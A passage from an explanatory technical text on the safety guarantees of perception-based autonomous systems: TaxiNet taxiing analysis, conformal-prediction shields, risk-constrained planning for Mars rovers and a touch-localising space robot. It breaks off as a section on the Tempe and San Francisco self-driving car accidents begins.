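The guarantee for the ACAS X safety filter held only while sensor noise stayed within limits that its designers could state in feet. A camera's errors are much harder to describe. Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. For each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) defines failure as straying more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

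### Counting errors instead of modelling images

A POMDP of this system would need the probability of every possible image for each position and heading. TaxiNet's images have 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. The image from a given position also varies with the light, the weather and the condition of the camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe this range of images mathematically.

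Some researchers replace the camera with a generative model, a second neural network that produces plausible images for a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used this approach to verify a taxiing controller in closed loop. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports a test with starting positions up to 9 metres from the centreline and headings within 10 degrees of it. A method that analysed two control steps together proved safety at 3 seconds, which two simpler methods could not do. These proofs cover the worst case only among images that the generative model can produce, so they do not cover fog if the model never learned to produce it.

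Păsăreanu and colleagues counted the network's errors instead. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and grouped its estimates into a few categories. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a model of the whole system. PRISM, a model checker, then calculates the probability that the aircraft fails within a given number of steps. The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps because its size depends on the number of categories, not the size of the network.

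The calculation treats errors in successive images as independent, so it has the same weakness as the obstacle-detector model that left out fog. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, but the network estimates its heading as "left", so the controller turns right. If the network still estimates "left" for the next two images, the controller goes straight both times, and the aircraft runs off the right side of the taxiway. If the errors are independent and the network gets the position right, the probability of these three misreadings is 0.304 × 0.107 × 0.107, or 0.35%. But if low sun affects 10.7% of taxi runs and makes the network estimate "left" throughout, the probability is at least 10.7%.

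Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of rejections. About 82% of the images passed, and the network's heading accuracy on them was 76%, compared with 70% on all images. The guard lowered the calculated probability of failure, but the calculation assumes that each new image has the same 82% chance of passing, which is doubtful if glare caused the last rejection.

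### Conformal prediction

The system can work with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction determines how large the set must be. It starts with n calibration images that were not used in training and whose true states are known. Each image gets a score for how badly the network did on it, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state.

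The designer chooses a failure level d, which is 0.05 for 95% coverage. The scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the score at rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − d), rounded up to a whole number.

For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new image is comparable to the calibration images, the score of its true state is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks relative to the calibration scores. That score is therefore at or below the threshold, and the true state is in the set, with probability at least k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − d.

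The rule works only if rank k exists among the n calibration scores:

(n + 1)(1 − d) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ (1 − d) ÷ d

Coverage of 95% therefore needs at least 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 calibration images, and 99.5% needs at least 199. With fewer images, the prediction set has to include every state.

Nineteen calibration images are enough for the theorem, but the guaranteed 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set can give a poor threshold. With 19 images, the threshold is the highest of their scores. If all 19 scores fall within the lowest 90% of possible scores, the true coverage is below 90%. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

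Coverage is also an average over states. If 4% of images come from the edge of the taxiway, where a mistake is most dangerous, the set can miss the true state in every one of them and overall coverage can still be 96%.

The ranking argument makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of its errors, but the calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the whole collection. Independent images taken under the same mix of conditions are exchangeable. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to landing, where it enlarges the box that a network draws around a runway.

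### From an image to the permitted actions

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets in a shield for the taxiing problem. The paper divides the safe positions and headings into 15 states, five positions by three headings. In its model, each steering command works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the aircraft makes one of the other two movements.

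Before the aircraft moves, PRISM calculates a risk for every state and action: the probability of failure over the next few steps if the aircraft takes that action and then makes the best possible choices with perfect knowledge of its state. An action is permitted in a state if its risk is at most a limit λ. During taxiing, the shield works as follows:

1. The camera takes an image, and the network gives a probability for each position and each heading.
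2. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of possible states.
3. The shield looks up the permitted actions for every state in the set.
4. The controller may choose only an action that is permitted in all of them. If there is none, the aircraft is "stuck".

The table gives the risks for an aircraft near the right edge, calculated from the published model with five further steps after the action.

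| True heading | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 96% | 96% |
| Straight | 13% | 16% | 91% |
| Left | 91% | 13% | 16% |

With a limit of 30%, an aircraft whose heading could be right or straight is allowed to steer left. If the heading could be right or left, no action is allowed, because the left turn that keeps the aircraft safe in one case makes it turn too far in the other. A larger set of possible states is more likely to contain the true state, but also more likely to leave the aircraft with no allowed action.

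### What the theorem covers

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for an aircraft that always knows its exact state. If it starts in a state with a permitted action and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within N steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ

With λ at 10%, the bound on the failure probability over 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Keeping the bound below 1% would require a λ of about 0.03%. In the taxiing model that would forbid every action, since even a centred aircraft that goes straight has a risk of nearly 3%. Scarbro and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general by giving an example of a system that reaches it exactly.

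In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) chose a finite horizon because the taxiing aircraft, like many systems, is certain to fail eventually. At each step, the aircraft has a 5% chance of turning right whatever the controller does. If it is pointed straight ahead, two such turns in a row take it past the heading limit. The probability of failure within two steps is therefore at least 0.25% from every state. Earlier shields for POMDPs required safety with probability one over an infinite horizon. When Scarbro and Mangal tried one of these on TaxiNet's measured errors, the aircraft got stuck in 91% of runs, and none of the runs finished.

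The theorem does not cover the conformal shield, which is meant for use when the aircraft's exact state is unknown. Scarbro and colleagues would like to prove that each permitted action stays within the risk limit with probability at least 1 − d, but they leave this proof, and any bound for a whole run, to future work. Even the result for single actions would assume perfect perception from the next step onwards.

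Coverage for each image guarantees much less over a whole run, as does a per-second bound on risk. With 99.5% coverage, the probability that at least one of 30 sets misses the true state could be as high as 15%, and with 95% coverage it could be 100%.

### Fewer failures, fewer completed runs

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield with a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in place of the aircraft. They placed it at random on a simulated taxiway and collected 5,500 images, using 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. They then measured how often the network produced each set of states and entered these frequencies into PRISM, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues had done with single estimates. Păsăreanu's team had calculated the risk of a fixed controller, whereas Scarbro's team also changed which actions the controller could take.

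The experiment covered runs of up to 30 steps, three coverage levels (95%, 99% and 99.5%) and three risk limits (30%, 20% and 10%). The baseline was a shield that relied on the network's single estimate. The conformal shield generally made failure less likely. At 95% coverage it also completed the task more often than the baseline, but at the higher levels it did so less often because the aircraft was very likely to get stuck.

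Scarbro and Mangal later compared the conformal shield with shields that keep a belief based on the whole history of images. The table gives their results for 20-step runs, with the error rates drawn at random from the range the data allow.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
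| Range of beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |

At 99.5% coverage, 171 of the 200 runs got stuck, 25 failed and 4 finished. The shield therefore prevented failures mainly by stopping the aircraft. Stopping may be acceptable on an empty taxiway where a pilot can take over, but it would be dangerous on a runway with another aircraft about to land. The single-belief shield completed more runs than either conformal version, probably because it uses earlier images, though the samples are too small to be sure it beats the 95% version. All of these failure rates are far too high for a real aircraft.

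### A change of weather or runway

The conformal guarantee can fail even if the weather stays the same. The calibration images come from random positions, but an aircraft under the shield's control visits some positions more often than others. If it spends more time near the edge, where the network may be less accurate, the sets will miss the true state more often than the guarantee allows. Scarbro and Mangal call this control-based shift. It changes how often the aircraft is in each state but not the network's error rate in each state.

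Darkness changes TaxiNet's error rates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports the network's results separately for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and misclassified 44 as one particular turned heading. It classified 499 dark images correctly and made the same mistake on 621, so a threshold calibrated on bright images provides no guarantee for dark ones.

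Adding dark images to the calibration data restores average coverage, but not necessarily coverage at night. If one image in ten is dark, the sets could miss the true state in 2% of bright images and 32% of dark ones and still meet the promised overall miss rate of 5%. A new runway with unfamiliar markings is worse, because no calibration image represents it. Neither test of the conformal shield included a change of weather or runway, so nobody knows how much coverage the shield would lose from either.

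For control-based shift, Scarbro and colleagues propose, but have not tested, running the shielded aircraft in simulation, collecting images from the positions it visits, recalibrating and repeating. Scarbro and Mangal also point to versions of conformal prediction that reweight the calibration data to match the new conditions or adjust the threshold as conditions drift. Reweighting requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of image has become. Adjusting the threshold requires learning the aircraft's true position soon after each estimate, and the threshold changes only after some prediction sets have failed to contain that position.

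Scarbro and Mangal's own remedy, the range-of-beliefs shield, estimates the network's error rates separately for each state, so the estimates stay valid when the aircraft visits different positions. It puts a confidence interval around each rate and tracks every belief that the intervals allow. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every one of those beliefs. In the taxiing model, the probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least βᴺ, if the true error rates lie within the intervals. With β at 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. In tests using TaxiNet's measured errors, 66% to 73% of runs avoided failure.

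The intervals offer little protection against bad weather, because they allow only for chance variation in the test data. TaxiNet recognized a straight heading in 67.5% of 7,035 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 69%. The true rate could easily fall outside that interval at night, and collecting more daytime images would make the interval even narrower. Engineers could use separate error rates for day and night, but the aircraft would then have to recognize which applied, and the engineers would still need new measurements for each unfamiliar runway.

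## Planning and control for space robots

A Mars rover's software has to assess some risks without human help, because nobody is nearby to free a stuck wheel and instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. An aircraft whose position on a taxiway is uncertain can instead stop and wait for its pilot. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Colorado Boulder have worked on planning for rovers with incomplete information about the ground ahead. A group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has developed a controller for a floating robot that has lost its cameras and locates itself by bumping into walls. Both groups had to deal with the problem that a limit on risk can hold on average, or at every moment, and still permit an unacceptable run.

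### A plan that keeps to its budget on average

In an ordinary POMDP, a single reward covers everything, so the designer has to decide how many points of scientific return a damaged wheel is worth. A constrained POMDP keeps the damage separate. It adds a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a limit ĉ on the expected total cost. The planner looks for the policy that

maximizes V_R(b₀), subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

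V_R and V_C are the policy's expected total reward and cost from the starting belief b₀. Nothing limits the expected cost at later beliefs. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show why that matters.

A rover must go through a cave using tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks has a cost of 10, and the limit is 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and the rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. If it indicates clear ground, the expected cost falls to 2.

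In a simplified version, the rover can either commit to tunnel B at once or drive up to the tunnels, take a free reading and then choose. A poster about the JPL project, Rossi, Pinto and colleagues (2025), *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, shows the rewards and costs:

| Choice | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel B at once | 10 | 5 |
| Tunnel A after a "rocky" reading | 12 | 8 |
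| Tunnel A after a "clear" reading | 12 | 2 |
| Tunnel B after either reading | 0 | 5 |

The best policy under the limit is to take the reading and enter tunnel A regardless of the result. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which meets the limit, and its reward of 12 is higher than the 10 for going straight to tunnel B. But in half of the runs, the rover enters a tunnel it believes is rocky, at an expected cost of 8, although tunnel B would have kept it within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

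This policy is the best answer to the problem as stated, because the limit applies to the average cost, so low costs in lucky runs allow high costs in unlucky ones. The best policy may even choose between plans at random. Suppose one plan earns 20 points at a cost of 10, another earns 8 points at no cost, and the limit is 5. The best policy then picks each plan half the time, for an average reward of 14, and half of the rovers follow a plan known in advance to have twice the allowed cost.

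Planning again after the reading doesn't solve the problem. With a fresh limit of 5, the rover would turn away from tunnel A after a "rocky" reading and take tunnel B for no reward. Its average reward would be 6, less than the 10 it could have had by committing to tunnel B at the start. The first plan included the reading only on the assumption that the rover would enter tunnel A whatever the result.

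### A limit for every branch

The repair is to make the limit hold after every history that the policy could produce. In a recursively constrained POMDP, every reachable history h must satisfy

W(h) + V_C(b) ≤ ĉ

W(h) is the expected cost of the actions so far, and V_C(b) is the expected cost of the rest of the plan from the current belief. With a discount factor, the second term is multiplied by γ for each step already taken. In effect, the rover subtracts each action's expected cost from a budget, and the rest of the plan has to fit into what remains.

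In the cave, taking a reading uses none of the rover's budget, so it still has all 5 units when the sensor indicates rocks. Tunnel A would use 8, so the constraint rules it out. Taking a reading is then worth only 6 points on average, and the best policy is to go straight to tunnel B for 10. Under the stricter constraint, the rover therefore earns two points less than with the self-destructive plan.

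Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the constraints of the new problem, there is a best policy that never chooses actions at random. They also prove that the belief and the remaining budget together contain everything the rover needs for its next decision, so replanning partway through no longer contradicts the original plan.

A worst-case limit would be even stricter, but with a noisy sensor the rover could never enter tunnel A, no matter how many "clear" readings it took. The same kind of limit would stop the vehicle with the obstacle detector from ever driving on.

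The recursive limit still applies only to average damage. If the budget is 5 and hitting rocks does 10 units of damage, the rover may enter a tunnel that has a 50% chance of being rocky. The budget also falls by the expected damage, even after the rover learns what happened. For example, crossing a patch with a 30% chance of rocks lowers the budget from 5 to 2, and it stays at 2 even if the rover hits rocks and takes 10 units of damage. Ho and colleagues suggest that limiting a probability or another measure of risk would suit some applications better.

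### How the planner searches, and what it found

The ARCS algorithm first computes a fallback policy that keeps costs as low as possible. It then builds a tree of possible histories, storing for each one the belief, the remaining budget, and upper and lower bounds on reward and cost. It repeatedly extends the tree, updates the bounds from the ends back to the start, and removes branches that exceed the budget or can't be part of the best policy.

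At the end of each branch, the rover switches to the fallback policy, and ARCS has to show that the remaining budget will cover the fallback's costs. Suppose the fallback costs at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.95. A remaining budget of 5 is then certain to cover only five steps, because the discounted cost of six could reach 5.3. Covering an unlimited number of steps requires a budget of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, unless the fallback's expected future cost is zero.

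If ARCS finishes, its policy meets every constraint and earns a reward within a chosen margin of the best possible. It may never finish, because its check is conservative and some problems would need an infinitely deep tree.

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. The table gives the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero, followed by the average reward. They simulated 1,000 runs of each policy, except the replanning version, which had 100.

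| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 51%, 12.0 | 0%, 6.1 | 0%, 10.0 |
| Tiger, with a limit on listening | 75%, −1.7 | 14%, −3.0 | 0%, −5.8 |
| Rover sampling 7 rocks | 41%, 12.0 | 18%, 9.6 | 0%, 11.8 |
| Rover sampling 8 rocks | 36%, 10.8 | 20%, 11.2 | 0%, 6.6 |
| Three tunnels | 50%, 1.6 | 31%, 1.2 | 0%, 1.0 |

CGCP met its own limit on average cost in most of these problems, so the violations come from the way the problem is posed. In the three-tunnel problem, CGCP entered the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after observing rocks there, while ARCS never entered it. Avoiding violations reduced ARCS's reward by almost nothing with seven rocks, but by nearly 40% with eight.

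Part of that loss comes from limiting computing time to 300 seconds. When the limit on cost was too high to matter, ARCS guaranteed a reward of 14.9 in the seven-rock problem, while a planner for unconstrained POMDPs guaranteed 23.9 in the same time. In a problem with 11 rocks and about 248,000 states, ARCS and CGCP both produced a policy in which the rover drove straight to the exit without examining any rocks, which incurs no cost but would achieve little on a Mars mission.

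### Bounds on the probability of success

A cost budget does not give the probability that the rover will complete its task. In *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) calculate upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of reaching a set of target states under any policy. The rover may take any number of steps to reach them.

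If the reward is 1 the first time the robot reaches the target and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward without discounting equals the probability of success. Discounting makes later successes count for less, so even the planner's upper bound may be below the true probability.

The lower bound comes from plans the algorithm has already found. For each plan, it stores the probability of success from every state. Suppose a rover can take a short route that succeeds with probability 0.2 if the ground is sandy and 0.9 if it is firm, or a long route that succeeds with probability 0.6 on either. If the rover assigns equal probability to sand and firm ground, the short route succeeds with probability 0.55 and the long one with 0.6. The rover can choose the better plan, so the highest achievable probability of success is at least 0.6.

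For an upper bound on the probability of success, the algorithm can assume that the rover sees the true state. The rover would then take the long route on sand and the short one on firm ground, and succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. No policy with a noisy sensor can do better.

The algorithm narrows the gap by looking further ahead. Suppose the rover can take one reading, which is right 80% of the time, before choosing a route. After a "sand" reading, the long route is still better, with a success probability of 0.6. After a "firm" reading, the short route succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76. The two readings are equally likely, so both bounds equal the average, 0.68. In larger problems, the search follows the most promising action, then the reading that contributes most to the remaining gap.

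Without a discount, a rover that waits loses nothing, so waiting can look as good as any other action, and a search may revisit the same beliefs forever. To detect repeats, Ho and colleagues' algorithm stores beliefs in a graph, and it periodically recalculates the upper bounds across the whole graph. The upper and lower bounds are valid whenever the calculation stops, and under certain conditions the lower bound converges to the true maximum. The team reports that the algorithm gave better bounds in less time than existing methods on almost all of its test problems.

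Rossi and colleagues propose using such bounds in a shield, which permits an action if its lower bound is above the required probability and forbids it if its upper bound is below. If the requirement is 0.90 and an action's bounds are 0.85 and 0.95, neither rule applies, so the planner has to calculate further or the designers have to choose a default. One of the poster's example tasks is to finish the science without running down the battery, and then to keep enough charge to get out of the shade.

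### A robot that locates itself by touch

The KTH robot operates in continuous space, so a planner can't list all its states. Vahs and colleagues imagine a robot inside a spacecraft that normally uses cameras to find its position from markers. The cameras fail, and the robot has to reach a repair station without entering forbidden areas. It has a map, but it can tell where it is only when an accelerometer registers an impact with a wall.

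The robot represents its belief as a cloud of thousands of particles, each a possible state. Between measurements, the computer moves every particle according to the robot's commands and adds a different random disturbance to each. When a measurement arrives, the computer gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of getting that measurement in the particle's state. It then draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. If the robot senses a bump, for example, most of the new particles will be next to a wall. The cloud can have any shape, including several separate clusters.

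To measure the uncertainty in the robot's position, the computer sorts the particles by their distance from the average position. With 8,000 particles and a confidence level of 99%, conformal prediction uses the 7,921st smallest distance as the radius of a circle that should contain the robot. If the circle fits inside the goal area, the robot can confirm its arrival.

The robot uses three controllers. The first steers its average position towards the goal, as if the robot were certain to be there. The second adjusts that command to gather information, and the third corrects any command that is too dangerous.

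### Gathering information on the way

The second controller uses a belief control Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from where it should end up, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. Here, the function W depends on the belief. It is positive while the robot is lost and zero or negative once the robot knows its position well enough. At every belief where the robot is lost, some command must satisfy

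expected value of W after the next measurement ≤ c × W

for a fixed c below 1. The controller chooses the command closest to the first controller's that meets this condition. When c is small, the robot has to reduce its uncertainty quickly. When c is close to 1, it can head for the goal and gather information along the way.

A second version of the condition requires W to fall by at least a fixed amount η per measurement, on average, until it reaches zero. The expected number of measurements is then at most the starting value of W divided by η, rounded up. In one simulation, W started at about 80 and η was 0.1, so the condition guaranteed only that the robot would locate itself within about 800 measurements on average, and the simulation stopped after 50.

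W can't be written by hand for thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues train a neural network by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every step the robot spends lost. They prove that the exact solution to this learning problem has the required properties, within certain limits, but the trained network only approximates that solution. In a toy problem with two particles, the first condition held for 98.2% of the sampled beliefs in which the robot was lost, and the second for 95%. The robot still located itself in every simulated run, but the theorem doesn't apply to a function that fails the conditions for some beliefs.

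### The safety filter

The third controller uses a belief control barrier function. If h is a robot's distance from the forbidden area, 1/h grows without limit as the robot approaches the edge. The filter limits the expected growth rate of 1/h, and this limit falls to zero at the edge. It applies this condition to every particle except the riskiest few, and finds the command closest to the original that satisfies the condition for all the remaining particles. With 8,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, it can leave out 79 particles.

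The filter identifies the riskiest particles by each one's closest approach to the forbidden area since the last measurement, not just its present position. Suppose the cloud drifts past the corner of a forbidden area, and at each moment a different 1% of the particles are inside the corner. Checking only present positions would give a risk of 1% throughout, even though 20% of the particles would have entered the area after 20 such moments. Using the closest approach counts all of them, so the guarantee covers the whole interval between two measurements.

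The filter's calculation is simple enough for the robot to repeat 50 times a second. Gathering information requires looking further ahead but doesn't need such frequent updates, which is one reason for keeping the three controllers separate.

### From one interval to a whole mission

Let d be the permitted risk in one interval between measurements. Vahs and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the probability of staying safe for M intervals is at least

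(1 − d)ᴹ

A small risk per interval adds up quickly. If d is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe through a mission of 1,000 intervals is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If measurements arrive ten times a second, that mission lasts 100 seconds.

To find the d that a mission needs, let D be the permitted risk for the whole mission. The guarantee must be at least 1 − D:

(1 − d)ᴹ = 1 − D

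1 − d = (1 − D)^(1/M)

d = 1 − (1 − D)^(1/M)

For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 intervals, D is 0.01 and d is about 0.00001. The paper prints a different formula, d = 1 − D^(1/M), which appears to be a mistake. With the same numbers, it gives d = 0.0046, which would guarantee only 1% safety over the mission instead of 99%.

A smaller d also requires more particles, because conformal prediction needs at least (1 − d) ÷ d samples:

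| Risk per interval, d | Guaranteed safety over 1,000 intervals | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 99 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 9,999 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | about 99,500 |

The KTH robot used 8,000 particles, which can support a d no smaller than 1 in 8,001. That gives a guarantee of 88% over 1,000 intervals, but only if the filter keeps every particle out of the forbidden area.

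The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the chances in each interval, however the failures are related. For a mission risk of 1%, this simpler rule also gives a d of 0.00001, so the assumption that intervals fail independently does not explain the low guarantee.

### Simulations and hardware runs

Vahs and colleagues tested the controllers in two main simulated problems, with 100 runs each. In the first, a robot moves along a line and gets its best measurements right at the edge of the forbidden area. In the second, it moves in two dimensions and measures its distance from an antenna, so it may not know which direction the antenna is in. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached the goal, the percentage in which it stayed safe, and the percentage in which it did both.

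| Controllers | Line: goal, safe, both | Antenna: goal, safe, both |
|---|---|---|
| Goal controller only | 51, 100, 51 | 53, 37, 33 |
| Goal controller and safety filter | 51, 100, 51 | 5, 98, 5 |
| Goal controller and information gathering | 100, 3, 3 | 97, 41, 40 |
| All three | 99, 100, 99 | 95, 98, 95 |
| Best tree-search planner | 66, 79, 56 | 0, 99, 0 |

On the line, gathering information without the filter led the robot into the forbidden area in 97 of 100 runs, because it could see best there. With the antenna, the filter alone kept the robot safe but almost always prevented it from reaching the goal. The tree-search planners, which handled every aim in one calculation, did poorly. But they solved a somewhat different problem, with a reward for getting close to the goal and a limit on expected cost, so their results don't prove that tree search can't work here.

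A third simulation had the robot bump into walls, with a sensor that gave a wrong reading 1% of the time. The permitted risk was 10% per interval, because under a stricter limit the robot would not have left its starting position. Over a full run of 50 intervals, this limit guarantees only a 0.5% chance of staying safe. With η = 2, the robot stayed safe in 97 of 100 runs, so the bound was true but uninformative, and the evidence for safety comes from the simulated runs.

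In this problem, lowering η from 2 to 0.4 let the robot put off gathering information. This cut the average path from 7.2 to 4.2 metres but also reduced the share of safe runs from 97% to 88%.

The controllers can also block one another. In one run, a bump left the robot with two clusters of possible positions. The goal controller pushed the robot towards the forbidden area, the filter stopped it, and the robot stayed in place until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a rule that makes the robot choose the most informative direction if it has gained no information for a second. This freed the robot in their example, but they don't claim that it always will.

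In the hardware tests, the robot floated on air bearings over a smooth floor, which imitates weightlessness in two dimensions. It used the information-gathering function learned in simulation, without further training. In one run, the robot bumped into the upper wall after 12 seconds, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again after 41 seconds to confirm that it had reached the repair station. Two more runs started from different positions that the robot could not tell apart, and it needed more bumps in one than in the other.

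These runs show that the controllers work in real time on a physical robot. The paper gives no success rate for the hardware, and three successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence. The robot also estimated its velocity from an external motion-capture system, with noise added artificially, so it had more help than the scenario suggests.

### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

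The theorem requires the filter to find an acceptable command at every moment. The underlying mathematics is sound for a single robot with a known position. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) proves that a barrier of the 1/h type keeps a randomly disturbed system safe with probability one. It also shows that a theorem Clark published in 2021, about a related barrier that doesn't grow without limit, is false. A particle that wanders at random meets that theorem's condition without any control, yet it can cross the boundary.

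The 1/h barrier works only if the robot can push itself away from the edge hard enough. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that the commands need to be unbounded at the edge. Work by So and colleagues shows that unbounded commands are not enough, because the push must also grow fast enough. If σ is the strength of the random disturbance, then near the edge the robot's speed away from it must be at least σ² ÷ 2h. A push that grows only as 1/√h, for example, still leaves some chance of crossing.

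The disturbance in the antenna simulation had σ = 0.04. If distances are in metres, the robot must retreat at 0.08 metres per second when it is a centimetre from the edge, 0.8 at a millimetre and 8 at a tenth of a millimetre. No real thruster can keep raising the speed this way as the robot nears the edge. The filter also acts only 50 times a second, and in a fiftieth of a second this disturbance typically moves the robot by about 6 millimetres. The robot could therefore cross the last few millimetres before the filter acts again.

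The cloud of particles makes an acceptable command harder to find, because one command has to suit nearly all of them. If some particles are near the left wall of a forbidden corridor and others near the right, a push that protects one group endangers the other. The robot then has to narrow its belief before it goes any further, and if it is too late for that, the theorem does not guarantee its safety.

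The second assumption is that the particles are independent samples from the true belief. Suppose the sensor never gives false alarms, and only 80 of 8,000 particles are close to a wall when the robot feels a bump. The new cloud's 8,000 particles are then about 100 copies of each of those 80. A guarantee with a 1% risk needs at least 99 independent samples, but the new cloud has only 80 distinct particles. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for small numbers of particles and holds only in the limit of infinitely many.

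Even infinitely many particles would give only the belief that the model implies, which can be wrong if the model is wrong. For example, if the model treats sensor errors as independent, a loose tool could mislead the robot by bumping it twice, just as fog misled the obstacle detector. The robot would then act on a wrong position, as Hakuto-R's lander did.

The third assumption is that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Suppose the permitted risk is 1% and 0.5% of the particles are inside a forbidden area next to a wall. The filter accepts this belief. If the robot then feels a bump, and a bump is 99 times more likely there than anywhere else, the share of particles in the forbidden area rises to 33%.

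Such a bump would have a probability of only about 1.5%, and the more common reading of no bump would lower the risk slightly. The average risk after a measurement equals the risk before it, by the rules of probability, so a measurement that carries information about danger must raise the risk for some readings. The rover in the cave had the same problem, because its limit held on average before the reading but failed on one of the two branches after it. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw a measurement make the belief unsafe in their simulations or experiments. But the proof requires that this never happen, and a few hundred runs can't rule out a rare event.

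### What has flown

The publications on both projects report only research on the ground. Rossi and colleagues list a robot demonstration in the Mars Yard, JPL's outdoor test area, as future work. The KTH robot has floated only over a laboratory floor.

The usual alternative to calculating a probability is to use "conservative, worst-case margins", as the JPL poster calls them. For example, NASA's Perseverance rover makes a height map of the ground from stereo images. For each path it considers, it estimates the worst tilt and the smallest clearance under its body that the terrain could cause. It drives only where both stay within fixed limits, and stops if it finds no such path.

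This check doesn't need a probability for each kind of terrain, and engineers can test it on known ground. But it covers only the next stretch of a drive, and a height map doesn't show how soft the ground is. In 2009 the wheels of Spirit, an earlier Mars rover, broke through a crust into loose sand, and the rover never got out. A planner that assigned probabilities to possible soil states could have accounted for that risk, but only if its designers had included a weak crust among those states.

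## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: two cars that misread the scene

A Mars rover that finds no safe path can stop and wait for instructions, but a car in traffic often has no action that is safe in every case. Braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision, and after a collision, moving the car may injure someone under it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. In both cases, the sensors had detected the pedestrian seconds earlier, but the software misinterpreted their readings. These accidents do not show how current cars behave.

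### From sensor readings to steering

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. It typically works in four stages:

1. Detection finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. Tracking links successive detections of the same object to work out its speed and direction. The software also gives the object a label, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
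3. Prediction estimates where each object may go next.
4. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of those predicted paths.

The tracks are a simplified belief about the car's surroundings. Each stage works mainly from the output of the one before, so the planner can't use information that the tracking stage has thrown away.

Uber's car was a test car with a human operator at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The Cruise car had nobody at the wheel, so its ADS had to handle emergencies itself. In either kind of car, an accident can result from a failed sensor, a wrong interpretation of good readings, a rule that selects a harmful action, or a company that doesn't fix such faults.

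### Tempe: nine changes of mind in 5.6 seconds

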